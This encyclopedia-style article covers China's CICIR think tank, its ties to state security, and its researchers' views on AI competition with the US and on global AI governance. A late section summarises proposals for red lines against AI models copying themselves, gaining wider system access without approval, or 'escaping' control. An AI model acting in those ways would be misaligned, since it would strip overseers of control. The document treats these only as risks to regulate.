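# China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations on AI and national security

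## What the institute is and who writes there on AI

The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR, 中国现代国际关系研究院) is a research institute in Beijing that studies foreign countries, world politics and national security. It has about 400 staff, publishes journals, grants master's degrees and doctorates, and sends reports to Chinese leaders. It has close ties to the Ministry of State Security (MSS), China's main civilian intelligence and counter-intelligence agency. Several of its researchers write on artificial intelligence, and foreign readers look for clues to what officials think in their work because of the institute's ties to the MSS.

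### From 1965 to the ministry

CICIR began in 1965, a year after Premier Zhou Enlai ordered new colleges and departments for the study of international affairs. It worked at first for the Foreign Affairs Leading Group, the Communist Party body that steers foreign policy. It kept working through the Cultural Revolution, when the other institutes in its field shut.

CICIR's website has given 1980 as the institute's founding year, and *China's think tanks* (Lee Seong-hyon, 2020), a newspaper column by a South Korean specialist on China, gives the same year. The Statesman's Yearbook's *China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations* (2018) gives 1965. The dates mark different events. The institute already existed in 1980, when the authorities allowed it to deal openly with foreigners, early in Deng Xiaoping's reforms. Its main journal started in 1981.

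The ministry was formed in 1983. Greitens (2025), in *Counter-Espionage and State Security*, traces it to a merger of the police ministry's counter-intelligence department with the party's Central Investigation Department, partly out of fear that the opening to the outside world would let foreign agents in. The new ministry took over managing CICIR. Some accounts add that the institute was placed back under the party's Central Committee in 1999 but kept strong links to the ministry. This is hard to reconcile with a January 2009 description in *Liaowang*, a journal of the state news agency Xinhua, which still called CICIR "subordinate" to the MSS.

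Lee offers a way to reconcile the two. Chinese bodies often answer to both a state organ and a party organ, and he describes CICIR as under the "dual jurisdiction" of the ministry and the Foreign Affairs Leading Group, with the party ranking higher.

### How firm the evidence for the tie is

The most detailed public account of the institute in English is *Profile of MSS-Affiliated PRC Foreign Policy Think Tank CICIR* (2011), by the Open Source Center, a US government unit that analysed foreign media. Some later accounts wrongly date it to 2009. Its cover is dated 25 August 2011, and its text discusses the Arab Spring. *Chinese Think Tank Profiled by DNI Open Source Center* (Aftergood, 2011), published that October, gives the same date. The error probably comes from the 2009 *Liaowang* article, which the profile cites.

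The profile is weaker evidence than its origin suggests. Its analysts worked only from selected media and did not coordinate with other parts of the US government, so it summarizes published claims rather than secret intelligence. Its best-known phrase, that CICIR is a "Soviet-style intelligence organ", comes from a 2002 article by the American political scientist David Shambaugh. The statements that the MSS pays most of the institute's bills and that the Foreign Affairs Leading Group is the institute's "principal customer" come from the same article, so they describe the arrangement more than twenty years ago.

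Nobody seriously disputes that CICIR is tied to the Ministry of State Security, but sources disagree about the form of the tie. *Cheng Ming*, a Hong Kong monthly hostile to Beijing, claimed in 1996 and 1997 that CICIR was the ministry's Eighth Bureau. A rival monthly, *Chien Shao*, replied in 2006 that CICIR had been the eighth bureau of the old Central Investigation Department, that its status changed with the 1983 merger, and that the ministry's present Eighth Bureau shadows and arrests foreign spies. If *Chien Shao* was right, *Cheng Ming* may have applied the old department's bureau number to the new ministry.

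More recent books on Chinese intelligence, by Alex Joske and by Peter Mattis and Matthew Brazil, identify the institute as the public face of the ministry's 11th Bureau. CSIS, a Washington think tank that translates Chinese policy writing, calls CICIR both "affiliated with" the ministry and "a bureau of" it in its summaries of a single set of articles from 2026.

Careers are another kind of evidence. Geng Huichang was president of CICIR from 1990 to 1993 and became Minister of State Security in 2007. In 2011 the Open Source Center found no other senior official who had worked at both CICIR and the ministry, though nearly half of CICIR's leaders had taught or studied at the University of International Relations in Beijing. According to Shambaugh, Zhou founded the university to train intelligence personnel. Yuan Peng, CICIR's president from 2018 to 2023, may be a second case. An encyclopedia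 entry, *Yuan Peng*, cites media reports that he is now a vice minister of state security under the name Yuan Yikun.

*Liaowang* is probably the strongest evidence for the link, because a state journal had little reason to invent something that Chinese media usually leave out. The bureau number comes from the work of outside historians.

### Staff and leaders

The usual figure of 400 staff is old, and the counts behind it measure different things. In 2011 the Open Source Center reported 380 people, including administrators, and 150 of the 380 were research fellows or associate research fellows. In 2020 Lee wrote that the institute had about 400 researchers but noted that its website listed 300. These counts don't establish whether the institute grew between 2011 and 2020 or how large it is in 2026.

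Yang Mingjie, already a vice president in 2011, succeeded Yuan as president in 2023 and was still listed in that post in 2026. He remains active in public, and *Navigating a new global security situation* (Yang, Charles and Piao, 2026) collects remarks from the launch of a security report at another institute in Beijing in April 2026.

### Where the work goes

MERICS's *Whispering advice roaring praises* (2024), a German study of Chinese think tanks, describes "official" think tanks as units inside party or state bodies that have the most direct effect on policy and the most controlled research. CICIR fits that description whichever account of its affiliation is correct. Much of what such units write is never made public.

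The government commissions some of CICIR's work. CICIR lists commissioned projects among its functions, along with sending results to "relevant government departments", but in 2011 its website described only one such project, on how China and other countries handle major emergencies. Policy reports for the top leadership go to the General Office of the party's Central Committee, and Lee explains that officials there vet them before any reach the leader. Scholars across China compete for the leader's attention, and CICIR reputedly has its own channel to the leadership.

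Outsiders learn of these internal reports mainly through leaks. In May 2020 the *South China Morning Post* carried a story about one such report, in which CICIR warned that hostility after the coronavirus outbreak could lead to confrontation with the United States.

In 1996 *Cheng Ming* also described two restricted bulletins that went to ministries, provinces and army units. One covered world politics and foreign policies towards China and came out every ten days. The other was a digest of foreign speeches, documents and press articles that came out every three or four days. The magazine also alleged that the MSS checked its secret intelligence against CICIR's open-source material before reporting to the Politburo. That would explain why an intelligence ministry wants a library of half a million books, but *Cheng Ming* tended to sensationalise, and the claims are now thirty years old.

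CICIR's journals are open to anyone. The main one, *Xiandai Guoji Guanxi* (现代国际关系, "Contemporary International Relations"), has been monthly since 1993 and reaches Chinese academics and officials as well as foreign specialists. Many of its articles come from outside CICIR. When the Open Source Center surveyed the issues from June 2009 to December 2010, CICIR researchers had written 26 per cent of the articles and scholars at other prominent Chinese institutions 36 per cent. Outsiders were still contributing in 2026, when CICIR researchers wrote two of six articles that the journal published after a seminar on US military action in Venezuela, and authors from Peking University, the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, the Central Party School and the army's National Defense University wrote the others. CSIS has also translated articles from the journal by scholars at Renmin University and Beijing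 Foreign Studies University.

An English journal of the same name is for readers abroad. In the same survey period, CICIR staff wrote over half of its articles and foreign scholars wrote 11 per cent. Translations from other Chinese journals accounted for 43 per cent. Readers who don't know Chinese therefore see a selection chosen by editors in Beijing.

CICIR researchers also write short commentary in English for outlets such as *China Daily* and the website China-US Focus. Outsiders can read this commentary in full, but the researchers write it for a foreign audience, and it may not match what they tell their own government.

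CICIR also holds meetings with foreign experts. Its department of international exchanges invites them, arranges trips abroad and deals with embassies and foreign media. Some meetings are track 2 dialogues, between experts only; track 1.5 dialogues also include officials. Participants hear what CICIR's researchers choose to tell them. The public may get a short notice, but whatever the researchers report back to Beijing is not made public.

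According to The Washington Times (2011), more than 100 leaked US embassy cables mentioned CICIR. Many quoted its experts as "academics", and not all noted its link to the ministry. Yuan was a visiting scholar at two American think tanks, the Brookings Institution and the Atlantic Council. While president of CICIR, he also joined the board of the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a US non-profit.

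### Holistic national security and the 2021 research centre

Much of CICIR's writing on AI is based on Xi Jinping's doctrine of a "holistic approach to national security" (总体国家安全观). Translators also render the Chinese term as the "overall" or "comprehensive" national security concept, and some write "state" instead of "national". Xi announced the doctrine on 15 April 2014 at the first meeting of the Central National Security Commission, the party body that oversees national security.

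The doctrine treats security as one system spanning many parts of national life. In the official formula, as CSIS translates it, the people's security is the purpose, political security is "fundamental" and economic security is the cornerstone. Military, cultural and social security are the guarantees, and China relies on promoting international security. Greitens finds the core of the doctrine in political security, which in practice means keeping the party in power, and in the doctrine's attention to domestic threats that foreigners might stir up. The MSS's own work has the same focus.

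The party wrote the concept into its constitution at its 19th congress in 2017. In December 2020 Xi set it out in full to the Politburo, with ten requirements for security work. *全球安全倡议的理论基础*, a Chinese essay on Xi's Global Security Initiative that CSIS has translated, calls the concept the first strategic thought in the party's history to become the guiding ideology for national security work.

A research centre devoted to the concept opened in Beijing on 14 April 2021, four months after Xi's statement. CCAS's *CICIR Sets Up Research Centre for Overall National Security Concept*, a notice from an Indian research group, places the centre's secretariat at CICIR and names Yuan Peng as secretary-general and editor of its first book series. Xinhua's *China sets up new national security research center* (2021) lists the centre's official tasks as adding to the theory, promoting it at home and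 abroad, and advising policymakers. Greitens calls the centre China's flagship institute on the subject.

The centre both explains a leader's doctrine and advises on policy, so readers have to work out whether a text from it restates the party's line or proposes something new. In 2021 the centre listed AI, along with the internet, space, the deep sea and the polar regions, among the "new frontiers" where threats were likely to emerge, because these areas lack clear borders and so fit poorly with older ideas of sovereignty.

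For the doctrine's tenth anniversary, Fu Xiaoqiang (2024) explained it at length in *总体国家安全观的理论建构、实践探索与世界意义*. Fu is a vice president of CICIR and the centre's deputy secretary-general. In 2011 he ran the institute's counter-terrorism centre.

### The people who write on AI

CICIR's main author on AI is Li Yan (李艳), who heads its Institute of Science, Technology and Cyber Security. Li was the institute's executive director in 2024 and, by June 2026, its director, with the rank of research professor. No unit of that name existed in 2011, when an institute for "information and social development" covered information security and internet opinion, and the arms control specialists covered cyber security.

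Li (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and National Security*, asks why AI matters for national security and how a state can build the capacity to protect itself. An essay from the same year argues for balancing security with development. A long article on international rules opened the first issue of a Fudan University serial from the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance (2026). The 2024 article appeared in a journal on smart devices and the Internet of Things, so readers who follow only CICIR's own journals would miss at least two of these three pieces.

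A second Li Yan at CICIR is easy to confuse with the first. The China-US Focus author page *Li Yan* lists its author as director of CICIR's President's Office, and the columns are mostly about American politics and Donald Trump's foreign policy. The page doesn't give the name in Chinese characters or connect its author with the technology institute, so the columns are not reliable evidence of what the AI specialist thinks.

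Li Zheng, also a CICIR researcher, came to AI from US studies and writes about it mainly as a matter of competition between China and the United States.

CICIR was also one of fifteen bodies that issued the Shanghai Academy of Social Sciences' *Research Report on Global AI Governance* (2024). The others included Fudan and Wuhan universities, the People's Public Security University and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology. Because so many bodies issued it, the report is much stronger evidence of what CICIR was willing to endorse than of what its own researchers think.

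## AI as a security problem and as a contest with the United States

### A frontier without borders

In 2021, CICIR's research centre called AI a "new frontier" because it has no clear borders, but why that makes it dangerous needs explaining. A state usually protects itself at its borders. It makes the law on its own side and controls what crosses, and when something harmful gets through, it has a fair idea where it came from and which government to complain to. Without borders, whoever arrives first can shape the rules, and everyone else has to guess what they are doing.

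This argument holds up well for AI models. Developers of "open-weight" models publish the weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone can then download and run the model, and customs officers cannot stop the file. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, described a controlled test of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The model built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each by studying security fixes that had not yet reached users.

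The argument is weaker for hardware. According to Bogaart and colleagues, 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10 per cent to China. Chips are kept in buildings under some government's jurisdiction, and Washington can restrict their sale to China because they have to cross a border. So AI is only partly a frontier in the centre's sense, and much of the contest with the United States is over hardware, which is subject to borders.

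### Li Yan's two questions

In the abstract of her 2024 article on AI and national security, Li Yan divides the subject into two parts. The first, which she calls the "sense of security" (安全感), concerns understanding why AI matters for national security and how AI affects it. The second, which she calls securitisation (安全化), concerns the practical question of how a state can protect national security effectively in the field of AI.

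She focuses mainly on the practical part. She describes securitisation as designing and controlling a process that produces capacity, meaning the ability to act effectively in a particular field. She writes that practice has advanced, but researchers have not organised it or drawn general lessons from it, and there are few frameworks to guide practitioners. She tries to build one from national security theory and the particular features of governing new technologies.

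The abstract gives no example of the capacity she means, which could be anything from technical testing to new laws. The journal's publisher is a research institute of China Electronics Technology Group, a state-owned company, so the journal probably has more engineers than diplomats among its readers.

Li's use of "securitisation" is easy to misread because most security scholars use the word differently. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025), in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, define it as framing a technology as a security issue in a way that justifies exceptional political and regulatory treatment. They looked for such framing in 25 speeches and statements about AI in the United States. Zeng (2021), in *Securitization of Artificial Intelligence in China*, applied the same idea to official Chinese writing and concluded that the central government treats AI as a security matter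 to mobilise local governments, companies, intellectuals and the public.

In the usual sense of securitisation, a critic can object that a government has securitised AI too much, by exaggerating a threat to win support or escape ordinary rules. In Li's sense, it is a capacity that a state either has or lacks, and it is hard to see why anyone would want less of it. If Zeng is right, articles like Li's are also part of the process he studied, since intellectuals are among the people Beijing wants to mobilise.

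### The race and the Manhattan Project

Li Zheng had already written about AI as an international competition in an essay of January 2024. According to the summary in China-US Focus, he argues that AI is at an early stage, so nobody can accurately predict all its risks and benefits, but nobody can risk ignoring the benefits or falling behind other countries. This is an argument for developing AI quickly despite the uncertainty. Its weakness is that every rival can reason in the same way, and then no country has a reason to slow down, however large the risks turn out to be.

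Li Yan also thinks that AI is young and unpredictable, but she draws a different lesson from this in *America's Genesis Mission* (Li, 2025), a short English-language essay for China-US Focus. The byline lists her post at CICIR's technology institute, so she is the AI specialist, not her namesake in the President's Office.

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order on 24 November 2025. He told the Department of Energy to combine federal scientific data, automated laboratories and the national laboratories' supercomputers in a single platform. Researchers would train AI models on the data to propose hypotheses and design experiments. Robots would carry out some of the experiments, and the results would go back into the models. The administration compared the effort to the Manhattan Project, and Li's essay mainly attacks that comparison.

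Li starts with the Manhattan Project, a secret project whose one clear aim was to change the course of a war. Today, she argues, technology, talent and money move freely, and no country can monopolise a technology. China also has a strong industrial base, solid research and a huge market. The competition runs from basic research to industry and from hardware to software, and she expects it to be long.

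AI also differs from the bomb as a technology. The bomb's makers were finished once they had solved specific problems in physics and engineering, whereas AI requires data, algorithms and computing power to keep improving together, and its value comes from use across many parts of society. Because nobody can tell which path will work, Li doubts that a government can steer discovery from one central platform. As evidence, she cites Chinese developers, who made advances in algorithms while they had limited access to advanced chips.

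Other Chinese scholars have made a similar case against nuclear comparisons. In *跨越核技术类比陷阱* (2025), Su Ruolin and Jia Kai of Shanghai Jiao Tong University warn against stressing what AI and nuclear technology have in common while missing how differently they work, and against treating China and the United States as new Cold War rivals while overlooking everyone else. They criticise the idea of controlling AI as the world controls nuclear technology, whereas Li criticises a programme for producing AI, but both arguments depend on the same differences between the technologies.

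Li's account of free movement is hard to reconcile with her own remarks about chips, which do not move freely to China. In 2021 the research centre argued that the absence of borders made AI a likely source of threats, whereas Li argued in 2025 that the same openness protects China because it stops the United States from keeping AI to itself. Both can be true, but a reader of only one of these texts would get a lopsided idea of how people at CICIR think about openness.

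Li also does not apply the argument to China. If central direction works badly for AI, that should count against the Chinese mobilisation that Zeng describes as well as against an American platform. She could reply that encouraging many local governments and companies is different from running everything through one system, but she does not discuss the issue.

### What is in the order

The order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025), makes the Manhattan comparison more narrowly than Li's essay suggests. Trump called for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition" to the Manhattan Project, which describes how hard the country should try, while Li's criticism is about method. The method in the order looks little like that of the bomb programme. The order requires the Secretary of Energy to list at least 20 scientific challenges, in fields from biotechnology to semiconductors,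 and to revise the list every year. It also provides for partnerships with companies and universities, and for scientific cooperation with other countries.

Her doubts about central control have a stronger basis in the order. It requires the energy department to bring the resources it uses for the mission into one "secure, unified platform", vet everyone who wants access, and apply rules on classified material and exports. But the platform serves research connected with the federal government, and American companies can still develop AI outside it, so the order does not attempt to control the whole course of AI discovery.

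Li makes one false claim about the order. She writes that it acknowledges that American scientific progress "continues to lag behind China" despite more private research funding, although two paragraphs earlier she correctly says that Trump did not name any specific country. The order contains no reference to China and no admission that the United States has fallen behind. The nearest phrase is that America is "in a race for global technology dominance".

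The mistake may have come from the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025), issued with the order. In it, the administration complained that scientific progress "has stalled" although research budgets have soared since the 1990s, and gave falling numbers of new drug approvals as an example. This compares American science with its own past and does not single out private funding. Li, or an editor or translator, seems to have turned it into a comparison with China, which would lead readers to believe that Washington had conceded something it had not. Her broader reading, that the programme is aimed at Chinese competition, is still a reasonable inference from the talk of a race.

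### The obstacles after a year

Chinese analysts differed over how much the programme would matter. Fudan University's *National Mobilization for the AI Era* (2026), published two months after the order, credits it with "extraordinary strategic weight". Li also called the mission a major effort and thought it sensible to pool resources, but she expected problems with unstable policy and funding, electricity demand, and coordination among so many parties.

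Her concern about funding was well founded. She wrote that the administration had cut federal research funding while betting heavily on AI, and that Trump's time in office is limited. The order supplied no new funds. The platform's first working demonstration, due within 270 days, was "subject to available appropriations", as were several other tasks. Funding was still a problem a year later. Wilkinson (2026) reported in *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* that Darío Gil, the energy department official who directs the mission, had been pressing Congress for more money for months. Zhang (2026) reported in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* that Gil also disputed claims that his office was diverting research funds to the programme.

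Work has started despite the shortage. In July 2026 the Department of Energy chose its first projects, nearly 300 across all 50 states, according to its announcement *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects* (2026). *US DOE Unveils 278 AI-Driven Science Projects Under Genesis Mission* (2026), from the news agency ANI, gives the exact number as 278, with 342 institutions taking part. Further awards in October brought the first-year total to 297, according to the department's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). These grant counts are evidence that the programme exists and has willing applicants, but they don't yet measure whether it speeds up science.

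Electricity is harder to judge. Li noted that the programme is supposed to help solve energy problems, but that in the short term training AI and running automated experiments use a lot of power, and parts of the American grid are old and short of supply. One of the July projects, worth $60 million, applies AI to building and running nuclear plants, but any extra power from it is years away. But Bogaart and colleagues found that new AI computing capacity worldwide was doubling every nine months, and most of the total since 2022 has gone to the United States, so any power shortage has not yet ended the country's lead.

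Coordination has gone better than Li predicted, at least on the surface. Nvidia, AMD, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were among the companies that committed $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits to the mission's consortium, according to *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* (Wilkinson, 2026). But she worried about the sharing of core data and intellectual property, and a company can donate credits without sharing either. Trump's order left difficult questions to be settled later, including who owns a discovery that comes out of an AI-directed experiment.

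### Chips and the gap between models

Li's most important claim about the rivalry is that limits on chips have not stopped China. She writes that open models such as DeepSeek and Qwen have put the country "at the forefront" and that American "chip embargoes" are not enough. Most of the measurements that bear on this claim, taken over a year, compare open-weight models with closed ones, which users can reach only through the developer. This roughly compares China with the United States, because the best open-weight models are Chinese and the best closed ones are American.

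For each open-weight model, Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counted the days since a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on a scale from the testing company Artificial Analysis. On 3 December 2026 the top-scoring open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, with 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and its successor, Fable 5.2, scored 368. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind closed models, so China was about three months ahead of the United States in models that anyone can download.

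Epoch AI combines many tests into a single index of general ability. *How far behind are open models?* (2026) separates tests with public questions from tests with secret ones. Two other measurements cover only cyber skills, such as finding and exploiting flaws in software: the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, also from Epoch AI.

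| Source | Date | What it covers | Lag of leading open-weight models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General ability | 3 months on average |
| Epoch AI | January to May 2026 | General ability | 4 months on average |
| *How far behind are open models?* | 2026 | Public tests | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | 2026 | Private tests | 8–10 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Cyber skills | 4–7 months |
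| Barry | October 2026 | Cyber skills | 6–7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | General ability | 93 days |

A modest version of Li's claim holds, since Chinese developers stayed within months of the American leaders through the year after she wrote. AISI also found that the lag in cyber skills had narrowed from the 6 to 10 months it measured through most of 2025. "At the forefront" is too strong, because every row of the table shows Chinese developers behind. The best single result supporting her claim comes from a different Artificial Analysis index. Willison (2026) noted in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the model scored 55 at its launch in October, above three leading American models and behind only Claude Opus 5.5, at 58.

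The smaller estimates of the gap warrant caution because developers can tune a model to public test questions, and the gap is about twice as wide on private ones. The estimate also depends on its date. Raschka put Kimi K3.1 Pro 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and the figure grew to 93 because a month passed without a better open model.

These figures cannot settle whether the chip limits work, because nobody can observe how China would have done with all the chips it wanted. There is evidence that the shortage hurts in ways that test scores do not capture. Krywko (2026) reported in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers three days after it unveiled an earlier model, Kimi K3, in July 2026, because demand had overwhelmed its computing capacity. One way round the problem is to publish the weights so that other organisations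 can run the model on their own machines. Li herself says that the competition covers everything from research to industry, and by that standard a company that can build a strong model but cannot serve its customers has only part of what it needs.

How Chinese models became so good is also disputed. American companies and security agencies accuse Chinese developers of distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. If they are right, some of the progress that Li credits to algorithms depends on American computing power, and the followers would find it hard to overtake. *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (佘, 2026), a Chinese commentary, concedes that Chinese companies are short of computing power and money, and that they released only lighter, faster models and no flagship from late July until K3.1 Pro came out in late October. It still treats K3.1 Pro as a counterexample,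 because Moonshot improved its model after American companies had tightened their defences against copying. That counts against the claim that Chinese models are nothing but copies, though copying may still have helped.

The real gap may also be larger than the measured one. All these comparisons use public models, and Raschka points out that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private ones. Chinese companies may hold models back too, but American companies have far more computing power to train models they do not release.

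## Proposals for international AI rules

Chinese and American developers are only months apart, so neither government can write the rules for AI alone. In a June 2026 article for the serial from Fudan's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, Li Yan argues that no country can, however advanced. She says that rules have fallen behind the use of AI and that four tensions keep them from catching up. She therefore recommends that governments lower their expectations in most areas, build on small practical projects, and set a few limits that nobody may cross.

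### Why the rules lag

Li dates global AI governance from 2017, when the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for communications technology, held its first AI for Good summit and the UN Secretary-General put AI on the UN's agenda. She now counts more than 50 initiatives, pledges and voluntary codes, but few binding global rules. Governments also lack the means to monitor dangerous systems and respond to them together. Negotiations take years while the technology changes in months or weeks, and the rules tend to favour rich countries and large companies.

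Li attributes this to the Collingridge dilemma as well as to a lack of goodwill. While a technology is new, nobody can foresee its effects, and by the time the effects are clear, society depends on it and changing course is difficult. Rivalry between the major powers makes the problem worse. The dilemma is a reason to act before the evidence is complete, which is hard to reconcile with Li's advice to proceed gradually. Her answer is mostly the red lines, which would stop a dangerous project before it did harm.

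### Four tensions

Li calls the obstacles paradoxes, though they are closer to trade-offs. The most familiar is between security and innovation. Strict approval rules can hold back an industry, while loose ones can let dangerous systems through. Her example of strict rules is the European Union's AI Act, which critics think burdens smaller companies. Her example of loose rules is the United States, which was criticized for letting risks build up under light federal rules, and she does not say where China falls.

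Li considers the conflict between coordination and diverging interests the hardest to resolve. Data, supply chains and risks cross borders, so states need common rules. But rich countries want markets and influence over standards, while poorer ones want technology and training. Companies worry about the cost of compliance, and civil society groups about privacy and fairness. Li says these differences are why summits keep ending in voluntary declarations.

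National security can also conflict with the global public interest. Li accepts that every government puts its own security first and is entitled to do so. She objects when a government stretches the term, because supply chains and technical standards then split into rival camps. Her example is the US Department of War, which in 2026 put the AI company Anthropic on a restricted list after the company refused to supply its models for autonomous lethal weapons and mass surveillance. She gives no Chinese example. Her complaint is awkward for an author at CICIR, because the institute promotes a very broad idea of security, called holistic national security. Li doesn't explain how to tell a broad idea of security from an overstretched one.

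The last tension is between shared ethics and cultural diversity. Most governments can accept principles such as fairness, and UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics has wide support, but governments disagree about what these principles mean. Li contrasts a Western stress on individual rights and privacy with an Eastern stress on the public interest, overall security and stability. She names autonomous weapons, deepfakes, social credit scoring and the use of data as points of dispute. Calling these differences cultural makes them look more fixed than they may be. A government that wants to watch its citizens has its own reasons, whatever its culture, and people within one country also disagree about surveillance.

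### From small projects to a global system

For most of the agenda, Li advises starting where agreement, urgency and technical means already exist. Her list includes common risk grades, early warnings, safety assessments for large models, data protection, tools for tracing deepfakes, joint responses to AI-enabled cyberattacks, and human oversight of autonomous weapons. Governments would have to adopt the same definitions and tests, and each would need an office that could receive a warning from abroad and act on it. Li sets no dates for the stages and does not say how to judge when one is complete. Oversight of autonomous weapons would not be easy to agree on. In the next article of the same issue, Xu Peixi of the Communication University of China finds states seriously polarised over these weapons, including over whether to have a treaty at all.

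Li wants small groups of countries, companies and research institutes to test models together, align their standards and exchange information on non-sensitive subjects. Countries that already agree would form a "core governance circle", and others would join as they saw results. She does not say who would choose the first members or pay for the joint testing. A bigger difficulty is that the countries that agree most easily are not the ones whose rivalry makes AI dangerous. A circle without both China and the United States would exclude many of the most capable models.

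The idea also resembles a White House plan that made Chinese experts uneasy, which was to work on cyber security with smaller groups of "likeminded" partners. *An Update on U.S.-China Cybersecurity Relations* (Segal, 2017) describes a meeting that CICIR co-hosted soon after the plan was announced. A Chinese participant replied that such efforts should add to UN talks, not replace them, and that the word "likeminded" would deepen divisions. Li's circle could meet this objection, since she wants it to grow and the UN to keep the leading role.

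She also wants to build rules into the technology. A global monitoring network would use AI to spot tampered models, deepfakes, automated cyberattacks and large campaigns to manipulate opinion. Forensic tools would trace harmful output to its source. Developers would register algorithms, test models before release and keep records from the time data collection began until they retired the system. Regulators would revise their rules often and let companies test new products in supervised trials called "sandboxes".

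Such a network would need access to models, internet traffic and user content in many countries. Li writes that states do not trust one another enough to share data or assess risks jointly, and she does not say who would run the network or see the data it collected. Open-weight models would be especially hard to monitor once users had altered them on private machines. A system that detects the manipulation of opinion must also monitor opinion, so a government could use it against its critics.

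Under Li's proposal, the UN would stay at the centre of AI governance, with regional groups, smaller coalitions and industry codes around it. Companies would carry the main responsibility for safety, research institutes would assess risks independently, and poorer countries would get training, computing power and a larger say. In 2025 the General Assembly agreed to set up an international scientific panel on AI and a regular global dialogue, but their roles are limited to assessing evidence and holding talks. Li assigns oversight to international organisations in general without giving any of them the power to inspect companies or penalise states. She blames slow, consensus-based diplomacy for the lag in the rules, although the same kind of diplomacy produced the UN texts she praises.

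### Red lines and loss of control

Li is much bolder on catastrophic risks and argues that voluntary pledges are no longer enough. She proposes two alarm levels. A model would reach the yellow line if it showed unusual capabilities or overstepped its limits, and its developer would then face a full assessment, closer monitoring and restrictions on use. The red line would be a credible path to mass casualties, the collapse of society, the paralysis of critical infrastructure or a threat to human existence. Research and deployment would then have to stop at once, and a third party would begin verification.

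She would also prohibit AI from making lethal attacks without human supervision, carrying out large destructive cyberattacks on its own, or helping anyone produce dangerous biological agents or other weapons of mass destruction. She would ban its use for large-scale political deception, and it could not copy itself, modify itself or gain wider access across computer systems without human approval.

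Li defines these thresholds only in words, giving no test score, amount of computing power or probability at which a path to mass casualties becomes "credible". She does not name the third party, explain how it would enter a laboratory that refused it entry, or set a penalty for continuing. It is also unclear what would allow a halted project to restart. She builds on the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, in which companies made voluntary promises about testing and sharing information, but those promises cover the companies' own models and do not include a way for governments to stop models developed by others.

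The ban on models copying themselves without human approval would be much easier to apply than the ban on political deception. A tester can observe whether a model copies itself, although "human approval" could mean a government's permission or only the developer's. But governments disagree about what counts as manipulating opinion, and if Li is right about ethics and culture, they will continue to disagree.

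Li treats the loss of human control over AI as a real danger but writes little about how it would happen. She lists "model escape" among the technical flaws that are hard to remove entirely, and warns that the consequences could be uncontrollable and irreversible. She cites appeals by hundreds of scientists and executives to make preventing human extinction from AI a global priority, and urges governments to give up wishful thinking about such risks. But she does not define escape, describe any test in which a model attempted it, or discuss how developers might give a model safer aims. For most of the article she lists loss of control alongside other dangers, such as deepfakes and unemployment. She treats dangers like loss of control as a reason to stop research only in the passage on red lines.

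### What repeats policy and what goes beyond it

Much of Li's programme was already official policy. The *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, included risk grades, agile governance, the use of AI to prevent AI risks, and support for discussing a new institution within the UN framework. The ministry's *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025) added sharing of threat information, emergency response and ways to trace AI services.

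The next official texts came from the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, a month after the date on Li's issue. Xi (2026), in *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System For Global AI Governance*, called for laws, monitoring and early warning to keep AI "always under human control", and for constant work on measures to "forestall loss of control". He also opposed "overstretching the national security concept", which is close to Li's complaint. The *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference*, published by Jiemian (2026), was more specific about companies. It called for leading developers to proceed with prudence and fit their models with guardrails, and for clear limits on what AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, may decide.

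| Li's proposal | 2023 Initiative | 2025 Action Plan | July 2026 speech and chair's statement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human control over AI | Yes | General aim of "controllability" | Yes |
| Controls graded by risk | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Agile governance | Yes | No | Yes |
| Joint emergency response | No | Yes | Yes |
| Leading role for the UN | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Core circle of countries that starts first | No | No | No |
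| Compulsory halt to research at a red line | No | No | No |
| Third-party verification after a halt | No | No | No |
| Ban on self-copying without human approval | No | No | No |

Li goes further than policy by calling for compulsion. The conference chair asked companies to be prudent, whereas Li would make them stop. Two other plans that Chinese ministries released at the conference do not go as far as Li either. According to the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Advancing Inclusive AI Development through Global Governance* (2026), one promotes platforms for sharing good safety practice. The other covers ethical oversight throughout an AI system's life, as Li does, but asks countries to act according to their own circumstances.

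Li's core circle departs less from the ministry's position. In the 2023 Initiative, the ministry opposed "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries' AI development. The circle would not be meant to obstruct anyone, but Li accepts that a few countries should move first.

The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), a new organisation in China, might look like the start of such a circle. Representatives of 29 countries founded it in Shanghai on 16 July, according to a notice from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026) on the signing. Eight more countries joined soon afterwards, and SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) describes the members as mostly Asian, African and Latin American, with some from Europe, a description that excludes the United States.

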